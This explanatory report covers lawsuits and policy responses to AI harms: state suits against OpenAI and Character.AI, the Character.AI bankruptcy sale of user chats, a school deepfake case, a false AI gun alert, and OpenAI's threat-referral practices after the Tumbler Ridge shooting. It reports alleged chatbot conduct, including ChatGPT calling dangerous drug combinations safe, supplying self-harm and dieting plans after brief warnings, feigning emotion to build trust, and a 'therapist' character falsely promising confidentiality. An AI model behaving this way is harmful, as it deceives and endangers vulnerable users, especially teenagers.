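The states again mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They allege that it told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe, and that the chatbot then encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites private suits by parents, including one whose teenage son died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of drugs was safe. The states also object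 to ChatGPT's imitation of human feeling, which they describe as a way to build trust and keep people using the app.

Much of the alleged deception concerns what OpenAI said about itself. The states point to the company's nonprofit origins, its pledge of computing power for safety research, which they say it never fulfilled, and the age rating of 12 or 13 and over it claimed for its app. These allegations are useful to the states because they can prove them from public statements and company records, without reconstructing any user's last conversation.

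The suits differ in some of their claims. Montana adds claims under its privacy law. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which draws on the Hugging Face break-in. California's own suit over the break-in, filed in November, relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A state judge has clear authority over what OpenAI tells consumers in that state, but it is much less clear that a county court in the Midwest can use a consumer protection law to control research in San Francisco. This request seems the least likely to succeed.

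OpenAI has answered the eight suits mainly in public statements. It points to parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, which it calls "industry-leading", and in August it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The company also wants states to write rules for the whole industry instead of singling out one firm, as Platformer reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal defense, since a company that misleads its customers is liable even if its competitors do the same. The safety features may help OpenAI more because they could persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, although they don't excuse what the company said before it added them.

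Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird pointed to a Politico interview in which Altman said people should put up with some harm in return for what AI offers. She said attorneys general refuse to accept that, Opsahl reports.

### Texas and Oregon

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, alleging deceptive trade practices and violation of the SCOPE Act, a Texas law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Several phrases in the petition match Florida's complaint word for word, including the accusation that OpenAI grew through "a web of deceit". But Texas seeks a different remedy: a ban on ChatGPT for minors, independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). A ban would go well beyond California's chatbot laws and would raise the same objection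 about teenagers' access that led Governor Newsom to veto AB 1064.

The Texas suit also shows how politics can enter these cases. Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, backed his campaign. OpenAI can easily use this to question the motive for the suit, though it doesn't make the allegations false.

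Oregon followed in November with a suit over child safety (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). Only injured users can sue under Oregon's new companion chatbot law, so the attorney general must be relying on older law. Oregon's suit focuses on children, while Florida's theory also covers adults who received bad medical, legal or financial advice.

### Character.AI from investigation to auction

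OpenAI can afford to fight a dozen states, but Character.AI ran out of money while states were still pursuing it, and those states had to find another way to protect its users.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, eight days after the state's data privacy law took effect. It was the attorney general's first case under that law, according to *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Kentucky alleged deceptive practices and the exploitation of children's data, and added claims under its older consumer protection law. Character.AI agreed that month to settle with Garcia and the other families, but private settlements don't bind a state. Other states were still investigating when the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12.

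A bankruptcy filing stops most lawsuits against a company. Federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing public safety and consumer protection laws, so a state can still seek an order about how the company behaves. It generally can't collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy process, where it has to wait alongside other creditors, so Kentucky could win its case and receive very little.

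Character.AI's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. The company held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats were linked to user profiles, and the data included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarizes a release from California's attorney general. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which one of these "therapists" promised that anything the user shared would stay private.

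On October 14, two days after the announcement, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court in Delaware. They asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale and warned that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's restrictions on minors' access because the company had adopted them voluntarily. On November 20 the states asked how the company had built its models and whether it had the right to sell them.

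By late November the coalition had grown to 42 members, with Florida, Maryland and Missouri among those that had joined. They objected to the sale because Character.AI had told its users that it did not sell personal information. The only bidder the company had disclosed was reportedly created a day before Character.AI picked it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The bidder offered $10 million, and the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

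States could use the Bankruptcy Code to contest a sale of personal data. When a sale would break a company's privacy policy, the court normally has to appoint an independent ombudsman to examine it. The judge can't approve the sale if someone shows that it would violate other laws, including a state's consumer protection law. Attorneys general had used these rules before. In 2015 a group led by Texas got RadioShack to sell far less of its customer data than it had planned. In 2025 many states fought the sale of genetic data by the testing company 23andMe, but the judge approved it.

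The auction took place in early December. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) reports a winning bid of more than $32 million, over three times the first offer. Users' data will go to the buyer, but the company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needs the judge's approval.

The states' objection probably contributed to the exclusion of minors' data, since the earlier deal had no such limit, though the new buyer may have had its own reasons. The buyer would still get chats from children who entered a false birthday, because they have adult accounts. The exclusion also doesn't cover any models that Character.AI trained on minors' chats. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete models built on improperly collected data, and Jones wants the court to determine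 where these models came from before any sale. Adults, who hold about nine-tenths of the accounts, received the same privacy promise but much less protection.

### Whether lawsuits come too late

Kentucky sued Character.AI about 22 months after Sewell Setzer's death, and Florida sued OpenAI almost 14 months after Adam Raine's. Both suits were quick for public litigation but too slow to count as emergency response.

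The best precedent for the OpenAI suits is the states' case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effect on children in November 2021, and 42 of them sued in 2023. Meta settled in August 2026 for $18 billion, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Platformer's report on the OpenAI suits credits the same legal strategy with winning $942 million from Meta, a figure that may refer to a different case or to only part of the settlement. Some of the settlement's terms apparently depend on what Meta's rivals do. If the $18 billion figure is right, the settlement cost Meta about a month of revenue. It came almost five years after the investigation began.

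A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks, before the case ends, if the state shows that it is likely to win and that the harm can't be undone later. Florida's complaint describes the harm as irreparable but requests only permanent orders. Florida can still ask for a temporary one. Until some state does, ChatGPT's design depends on OpenAI's own decisions.

The threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behavior sooner than the lawsuit does. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in late 2025, while states were investigating it and families were suing. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines filed their case. Outsiders can't tell how much attorneys general contributed to these changes, and the families' lawsuits probably influenced OpenAI more.

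The bankruptcy moved quickly because Character.AI needed a judge's permission to complete the sale, so the states could object before anything happened to the data. In an ordinary consumer protection case, the company can continue the practice the state is challenging until the state wins or the two sides settle.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

No American jury has yet found that a chatbot caused a suicide. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues in its defense that ChatGPT kept urging Adam to seek help. A jury would have to decide what he would have done without the chatbot, a hard question on which expert witnesses will disagree.

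States can avoid much of this problem by making deception their lead claim. For that claim, Florida needs to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead parents, and some of its evidence supports this well. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then supplied detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. If the tests were fair, the results contradict a promise of safety by default, whether or not any child acted on the answers.

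Florida's evidence of actual injury is weaker. The complaint relies heavily on other people's lawsuits, news stories and published studies. One study is a four-week MIT Media Lab experiment in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. A judge could find the study concerning without accepting it as proof that ChatGPT makes people lonely.

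Proof of deception can support penalties and an order to stop making the false claims. Florida's negligence and product liability counts could bring much larger damages, but they require proof that ChatGPT caused the injuries. On causation, the state's demand for documents may matter more than its complaint, because internal tests, safety warnings and records of how often ChatGPT's filters failed would be stronger evidence than anything now public.

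### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but not for their own words. OpenAI's model composes ChatGPT's replies, so most lawyers who have written on the question doubt that the law covers those replies, as do the two members of Congress who wrote the law. A company can argue that the model only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request, and no appeals court has settled the question. When Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's suit, it relied on the First Amendment and did not raise Section 230.

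The deception claims avoid most of this argument. OpenAI wrote its own advertisements, and the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The company can argue that "safety is core to our mission" is a general aspiration that no reasonable person would treat as a guarantee, and that the app warns users to check its answers. It will have more trouble defending a specific claim, such as an age rating or a statement that teenagers are safe by default.

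Free speech becomes a bigger obstacle when a state objects to the replies themselves. Florida argues, for example, that ChatGPT misleads people by using first-person pronouns and emotional language. An order to stop using the word "I" would let a judge control how a chatbot talks, and courts are wary of controlling expression. Florida could more easily defend a request for age checks, alerts to parents, or a rule that ChatGPT must end a conversation about suicide and connect the user to a crisis line, because a judge could more easily treat these as rules about a product's design. Even these orders could face a First Amendment challenge.

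## School districts: fake nude images and a false gun alert

School districts have to respond to AI incidents the same day, often before anyone can prove what happened, while an attorney general can spend months building a case. Two responses in 2025 went wrong in opposite ways. In Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, school staff held back because they couldn't find the fake nude images that girls had reported. In Baltimore County, Maryland, police drew guns on teenagers over an alert that safety staff had already canceled.

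### Lafourche Parish, August 26, 2025

Around 7 a.m., a 13-year-old girl and two friends went to the guidance counselor at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux. They had heard that boys were sharing AI-generated nude images of girls at the school. The 13-year-old had come to support her friends and did not yet know there were images of her too. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, reconstructed the day for the Associated Press, partly from a recording of her disciplinary hearing.

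The principal questioned students, but nobody took responsibility. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing. The students were using Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after someone views them, so he had little chance of finding anything. More girls reported during the day that they were victims. In the afternoon the 13-year-old asked to call her father and, she says, the school refused. The sheriff and the superintendent later said that parents had been contacted that day. Both accounts could be true, since her father remembers a morning conversation with the counselor that left him thinking the images were only a rumor.

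At 2 p.m. the principal checked again and still had no pictures. About fifteen minutes later the girl boarded her bus and saw a boy showing a friend fake nude images on his phone. She slapped him, hit him again, and then punched and stomped on him after two classmates joined in. Someone posted a video of the fight on Facebook.

The fight led to the discovery of the images. According to the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information* (2025), detectives investigating the video obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts and found AI-generated nude images of eight girls and two adults. On September 15 they charged one boy with ten counts under a 2024 state law against distributing such images. They charged a second boy in December and decided not to charge the girl.

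The school district instead punished the girl, sending her to an alternative school and expelling her for 89 school days. It won't say whether it disciplined either boy, citing federal student privacy law. After more than ten weeks, the school board let her return on probation, though KPEL, a local radio station, reports that the expulsion stayed on her record. Her family said it would sue the district in federal court, according to CBS News. The district denies that it failed to respond.

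The school failed at containment. Several girls had reported the images and named the boy they suspected, and the school could have moved him to another bus for one afternoon without deciding whether he was guilty. The sheriff and superintendent argue that officials had no reason to change the normal dismissal because they had found no image and no sign of coming violence. The principal defended her doubts at the hearing by saying that "kids lie a lot", and schools do hear many false rumors. But wrongly moving the boy would have done him very little harm compared with the great deal the girls stood to lose.

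The district was poorly prepared. It was only starting to write AI policies, its guidance for schools dealt mainly with academic work, and its cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018. The superintendent says staff followed every protocol for reporting misconduct. That may be true, but the district had no protocol for fake nude images.

Most of the known changes came from the state. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 782* (2026), which took effect on August 1, raised the maximum sentence for distributing an AI-generated nude image of someone under 17 from six months to five years. Only the juvenile system can deal with offenders under 14. During the first five days of each school year, public school principals must explain the offenses to students in sixth grade and above and give parents a form to sign. *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026),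 by the law firm Phelps Dunbar, traces the act to the Lafourche case. *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026) reported that the family's lawyer also wanted the software companies held liable, but the act exempts online services from its new possession offense.

A second law bans students and school employees from using deepfakes to harass a student. It lets the state education board write rules to carry out the ban, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 496 (SB 346)* (2026). Neither law specifies what a principal should do right after a student reports a fake image, but the board could address this in its rules.

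### Baltimore County, October 20, 2025

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that scans security camera footage for guns. The district introduced it in 2023 and had it running in every school by the following spring, under a three-year contract worth $2.6 million. When the software flags a possible gun, trained staff in the district's safety office review the image. They either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it. Principals receive the alerts too, but only for information.

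Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three teammates after football practice, eating chips. The table follows the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened | Who knew the alert was canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert for review | There was no cancellation yet |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the image and canceled the alert | The three reviewers, and anyone who read the cancellation text |
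| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours | The principal had not noticed the cancellation |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | The report he was answering did not reflect it |

Police ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the lawsuit the students filed a year later. The officers found no weapon. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report on the suit, says an officer allegedly explained afterwards, "it's the Omnilert."

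Maryland's inspector general for education investigated after receiving complaints. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image, and that the inspector general found zooming in could make a person miss the cancellation text. The principal noticed the text only after police had cleared the grounds. The district said it had trained administrators in person before the system went live, but it could not produce attendance logs.

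People caught the software's mistake within two minutes, but the response then failed because the district sent alerts to fifteen people and made only a few of them responsible for acting on them. The principal's call to the police bypassed the reviewers. The warning also lost detail as it was passed on. The software had estimated a 90% probability that a shape in a camera image was a gun, but officers set out in response to a report of a person with a weapon.

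The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required contacting police. The students' complaint calls the rest false positives, though some might have correctly spotted a real gun that needed no police response, such as one on an officer's belt. Still, anyone who knew the figure would have had good reason to call the safety office before the police.

The company blamed the false alert on the lighting on the chip bag, while the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered it. The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not consider race. Allen's grandfather, who is Black like Allen, doubts this finding. His doubt is reasonable, because software that does not consider race can still make more mistakes with darker-skinned people, and only a comparison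 of error rates would show whether this software does.

The district kept Omnilert and retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. Administrators with a concern must now call senior district staff, and police reminded school officers of their after-hours procedures. The district also accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people get alerts, use the company's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year.

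Four students sued the district, the county, Omnilert and individual officials on November 17, 2026. They want damages and an order barring the county from using gun detection software until it has adequate procedures. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. That seems too strong, since the reviewers followed a protocol and it worked. The better argument is that canceling the alert did not stop anyone outside the safety office from acting on it.

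To fix this, the students' lawyers recommend in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers tell officers when a call started with an AI alert. The second measure would cost almost nothing and would give officers a reason to look at the teenager's hands before drawing their guns.

### How common fake nude images are

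Sexual deepfakes are common enough that most large districts should expect a case. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, surveyed about 1,300 high school students and 1,000 teachers in the summer of 2024 for its report *In Deep Trouble*. Fifteen percent of the students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the previous year. A single image can reach a whole school, so this figure doesn't measure how many students were victims. Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 that autumn, and about 6% of the teenagers said someone had made a fake nude of them.

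Both surveys are now about two years old, and the tools have become easier to use since. There is less evidence on how well schools have prepared. About six in ten teachers in the 2024 survey had not heard whether their school or district had a procedure for such images. Some of those districts may have had one, but a procedure that teachers haven't heard of would be of little use to a girl who goes to a teacher first.

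### What the law requires of schools

Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money, applies most directly. Under the Department of Education's 2020 rules, which are in force again since a court struck down their replacement in January 2025, a public school has to respond as soon as any employee learns of sexual harassment or an allegation of it. If the images in Lafourche met the definition, the school's duty began when the counselor learned of them at 7 a.m., even if no one had found a picture. The school had to offer the girls supportive measures, such as schedule changes or limits on contact. It could not punish the boy before a formal process, but it probably could have moved him to another bus temporarily.

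Winning damages is harder because, under the Supreme Court's *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), a family has to show that the school was deliberately indifferent to severe and pervasive harassment that it knew about. Lafourche officials interviewed students and involved a deputy on the first day, which gives them a real defense even though their response was inadequate.

Every state also requires school staff to report suspected child abuse. Many of these laws focus on abuse by a parent or caregiver, so it can be unclear whether they cover a fake image made by a classmate. This question is now part of a court fight in Pennsylvania, where more than a dozen parents and daughters allege that a private school failed to act while boys generated hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.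 They also allege that the school failed to tell the police. WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the school says it met its legal duties. Legislators could remove the doubt by naming these images in the reporting law.

Most states now have criminal laws on fake sexual images, and these can put school staff at legal risk when they collect evidence. Louisiana's Act 782 makes it a crime to possess an AI-generated nude image of someone under 17 without authorization, and adds up to two years if the offender is an educator and the victim a student. It exempts people who received an image without wanting it, but contains no clear exception for a principal who asks a student to forward one as evidence. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a principal acting in good faith, but it is safest to let police collect the images.

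The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person, including AI-made images, without consent. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim or an authorized representative, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A family whose request goes unanswered can complain to the commission but can't sue the platform under the act.

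The rule would have done little on the day of the Lafourche incident. The platform was already deleting the messages, the boy had images on his phone, and the bus ride home came well before a 48-hour deadline would have expired. The rule is more useful afterwards, when someone reposts an image publicly.

### Limits on student AI use in New York and Los Angeles

Some districts are trying to prevent trouble by keeping students from using generative AI. In September 2026, the two largest in the country announced bans, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

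Districts have good reason to pause the use of AI, because they are responsible for the tools they give to children and need time to check what each product does with children's data and how it answers a child in distress. Younger students also have the most to lose if a chatbot writes their essays before they have learned to write one. But AI is now part of ordinary search engines and office software, so a ban is hard to define and harder to enforce. Under a ban, students who have AI at home will keep using it, and the rest will lose the one place where a teacher might have taught them how.

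The bans offer weak protection against incidents like the two above. A boy can make a fake nude at home on his own phone, and limits on student use do not apply to the software a district buys to monitor its students. State laws on chatbots for minors reach further in one respect, because they bind the company wherever the child is.

Research has not settled whether AI helps students learn, either. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, which found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. This is some reason to prefer rules about how students use AI over a complete ban, but a weak one, because 52 studies can't cover every age and subject, and studies of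 learning don't measure harassment or privacy harms. New York and Los Angeles could add better evidence by comparing schools before and after the change.

### The first day, and what the state can add

When a student reports a fake nude image, the district should put one administrator in charge and write down what each student says. The administrator should call the police and the parents of every child named, and let victims call home if they ask. Staff should not search for the images, copy them or ask anyone to send them. A school with reasonable suspicion can usually take a student's phone and hold it while police seek a warrant. Police can also order a platform to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days without a court order, which matters with an app that deletes messages.

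Before dismissal, the school should separate the accused student from the victims in class and on the bus, and offer the victims counseling. By evening it can help parents send removal requests, which start the 48-hour deadline. It should also put off any discipline of a victim who lashed out until it knows what happened to her.

When a school's own software sends a false alert, the district has only minutes to respond. The office that cancels an alert should always phone the police dispatcher itself instead of relying on a text. If officers have already stopped a student, the district should call the family that night, save the footage and messages, and switch the software off until it knows which step failed.

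Few districts can work all this out alone. A state can write a model procedure with deadlines, give school staff legal protection when they handle evidence in good faith, and lend small sheriff's offices a digital forensics specialist. It can also test detection software once on behalf of all districts, which would be cheaper than leaving each one to rely on the vendor's claims.

Maryland's AI Ready Schools Act, signed in May 2026, gave districts 120 days from the state's guidance to set their AI policies, according to Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*. According to a March analysis by the Maryland General Assembly, the bill would make districts follow state technology standards when they buy AI tools. But Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026) notes that the guidance is mostly about classrooms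 and that the first report of the new state group on AI in schools is not due until December 2027.

Maryland also has a review process that would suit AI incidents. After a school safety incident in September 2025, one district notified the Maryland Center for School Safety, met with police and the center within three weeks, and filed a report two months after the notice. One lesson was that staff had not known which office should send the first alert to parents. The state could require the same review whenever an AI tool leads police to stop a student, and send the findings to every other district that uses the tool.

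## Fusion centers and the warnings in chatbot conversations

In Lafourche Parish and Baltimore County, people at the school raised the alarm, rightly or wrongly. But someone planning an attack may describe it only to a chatbot, and then the first people to see the warning could be a company's safety reviewers, who may be far from the police who could act on it. Every state has a fusion center, an office meant to get this kind of information to the right police force. Yet in Las Vegas in 2025 and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in 2026, police learned what the attackers had told ChatGPT only after the attacks.

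### What a fusion center is

Fusion centers grew out of failures to share information before September 11, 2001. In April of that year, an Oklahoma state trooper gave a speeding ticket to Nawaf al-Hazmi, a future hijacker. The CIA had connected him with al-Qaeda more than a year earlier, but the trooper had no way to know that. Over the next few years, states set up centers where police, federal agents and analysts could compare what they knew. When GAO, Congress's auditing agency, contacted 58 of them in 2007, officials at 43 described their centers as operational.

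President George W. Bush approved a national network of fusion centers in 2006, according to the West Virginia Fusion Center, and Congress passed a law on the centers the next year (6 U.S.C. 124h). State and local governments own and run the centers, and the law directs the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to support them with staff, training and guidelines. The National Governors Association's *State Cyber Asset Alignment and Organization* is therefore a little misleading when it says DHS established the centers under that law.

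The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute that has criticized fusion centers, counts 80 of them. Some serve a whole state and others a large urban area. In 2018, police agencies managed about three-quarters of the centers, and the average center had around 35 state and local staff, nearly half of them analysts. Federal grants and state and local budgets fund the centers. DHS also places its own intelligence officers in them, according to DHS and NACCHO's *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security* (2026).

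The centers originally focused on terrorism, but most now take in information about any crime or hazard. A chatbot user who threatens his former coworkers therefore falls within their work even if he has no political motive.

### From a tip to a police visit

Suppose an AI company reports that a man in Ohio has told its chatbot he plans to shoot people at his old workplace. A fusion center analyst first judges whether the danger is immediate and, if it is, calls his local police before continuing. She checks his name against police records and earlier tips. She can also ask other centers and federal agencies for information, which helps if he recently moved from another state. She then closes the tip, keeps it on file, or sends it to local detectives or the FBI.

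The police then decide whether to visit him, ask a judge for a search warrant, or, in the roughly twenty states that allow it, ask a court to take away his guns temporarily. They may not be able to arrest him, because laws against threats generally cover threats communicated to another person, and a message to a chatbot may not count.

A federal privacy rule, 28 CFR Part 23, limits what a center may keep in criminal intelligence databases that run on certain federal grants. A center may enter a person only on reasonable suspicion that he is involved in a crime, and it must delete the entry after five years unless it confirms that the information is still valid. It may not record someone's political or religious views unless they relate directly to the suspected crime. A violent fantasy typed into a chat window may fall short of reasonable suspicion, so centers often hold unconfirmed tips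 in a separate file, which the rule doesn't govern in the same way.

The agency that first receives a tip can also fail to pass it on. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might shoot up a school. The tip line's staff closed the matter without telling the Miami field office. About six weeks later Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

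### Las Vegas, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks and fuel exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Army special forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the blast. Seven people had minor injuries.

Investigators then found that in the days before, he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Sheriff Kevin McMahill announced this on January 7 and called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that it was helping the investigation and that the chatbot had given only information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts.

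Nothing public suggests that OpenAI noticed the questions beforehand, and it isn't obvious that it should have. A hunter or a fireworks buyer might ask any one of these questions. If he could have found the same answers with a search engine, ChatGPT was probably not a substantial cause of the explosion, and the case would fall outside the definition of an AI-caused incident. The questions were mainly useful to police as evidence that helped them reconstruct his plan.

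### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

In Tumbler Ridge the company did notice. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. The dead included an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and she wounded 27 other people, according to the B.C. government (2026).

Ten days later Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without referring her to police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, explaining that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

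After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after police released her name. It then gave the account to the police.

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the first account believed its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders overruled them. No court has tested either claim.

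O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria, so that a user no longer had to spell out a target, method and time, and that it would refer the same account if it were discovered now. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April, Sam Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices much of rural Canada.

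### The province's lawsuit

British Columbia first pressed for national rules in a letter from its attorney general, Niki Sharma, asking Ottawa for "clear reporting thresholds" for all AI companies, according to the B.C. government (2026). In July the province announced it had hired lawyers to pursue OpenAI. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits around the start of September, and Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

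The province sued on September 21 in federal court in San Francisco. Its central claim is that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the conversations. The province chose California because OpenAI made the decision there, and it plans to spend any award on the town, including a school to replace the one it is tearing down.

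The province was careful to write "could" in its claim. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Officers who visited in June 2025 might have found guns, or the teenager might have told them she had been making things up. To recover damages, the plaintiffs will have to persuade a court that a call would probably have changed what happened in February.

The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. In November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. They argued that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists and that the First Amendment protects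 conversations with a chatbot. The statute's wording strongly supports the first argument. The second fits poorly with the plaintiffs' main complaint, that the company did not make a phone call.

On December 3 the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to seal the conversations wholesale. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), her order allows redactions only for instructions on making weapons and for references to third parties. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on the privacy of stored messages, applies to ChatGPT.

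### When a company may tell police

The Stored Communications Act, written in 1986 with email and similar services in mind, generally bars the companies it covers from giving the government the contents of customers' messages without a warrant. In an emergency, a company may hand over messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not require the company to do so.

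Whether or not the Act covers chatbots, it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from warning an American police force about a user it believed was about to kill someone. Foreign police are a harder case, because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States. That may explain why information in a Brazilian case this year went through the FBI. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Brazil held the man for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

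Federal law requires providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Providers have no similar duty to report a user who says he is going to shoot people.

OpenAI therefore sets its own threshold, which *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes. Software first flags a conversation or an account. Trained reviewers read it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts advise on the difficult ones. The company notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm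 cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say which agencies received them, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it will choose what the reports contain.

Parents may sometimes be warned before police are. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has alerted parents since July when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence. Van Rootselaar may still have been 17 when OpenAI banned her, but such an alert would have helped only if a parent had linked accounts with her.

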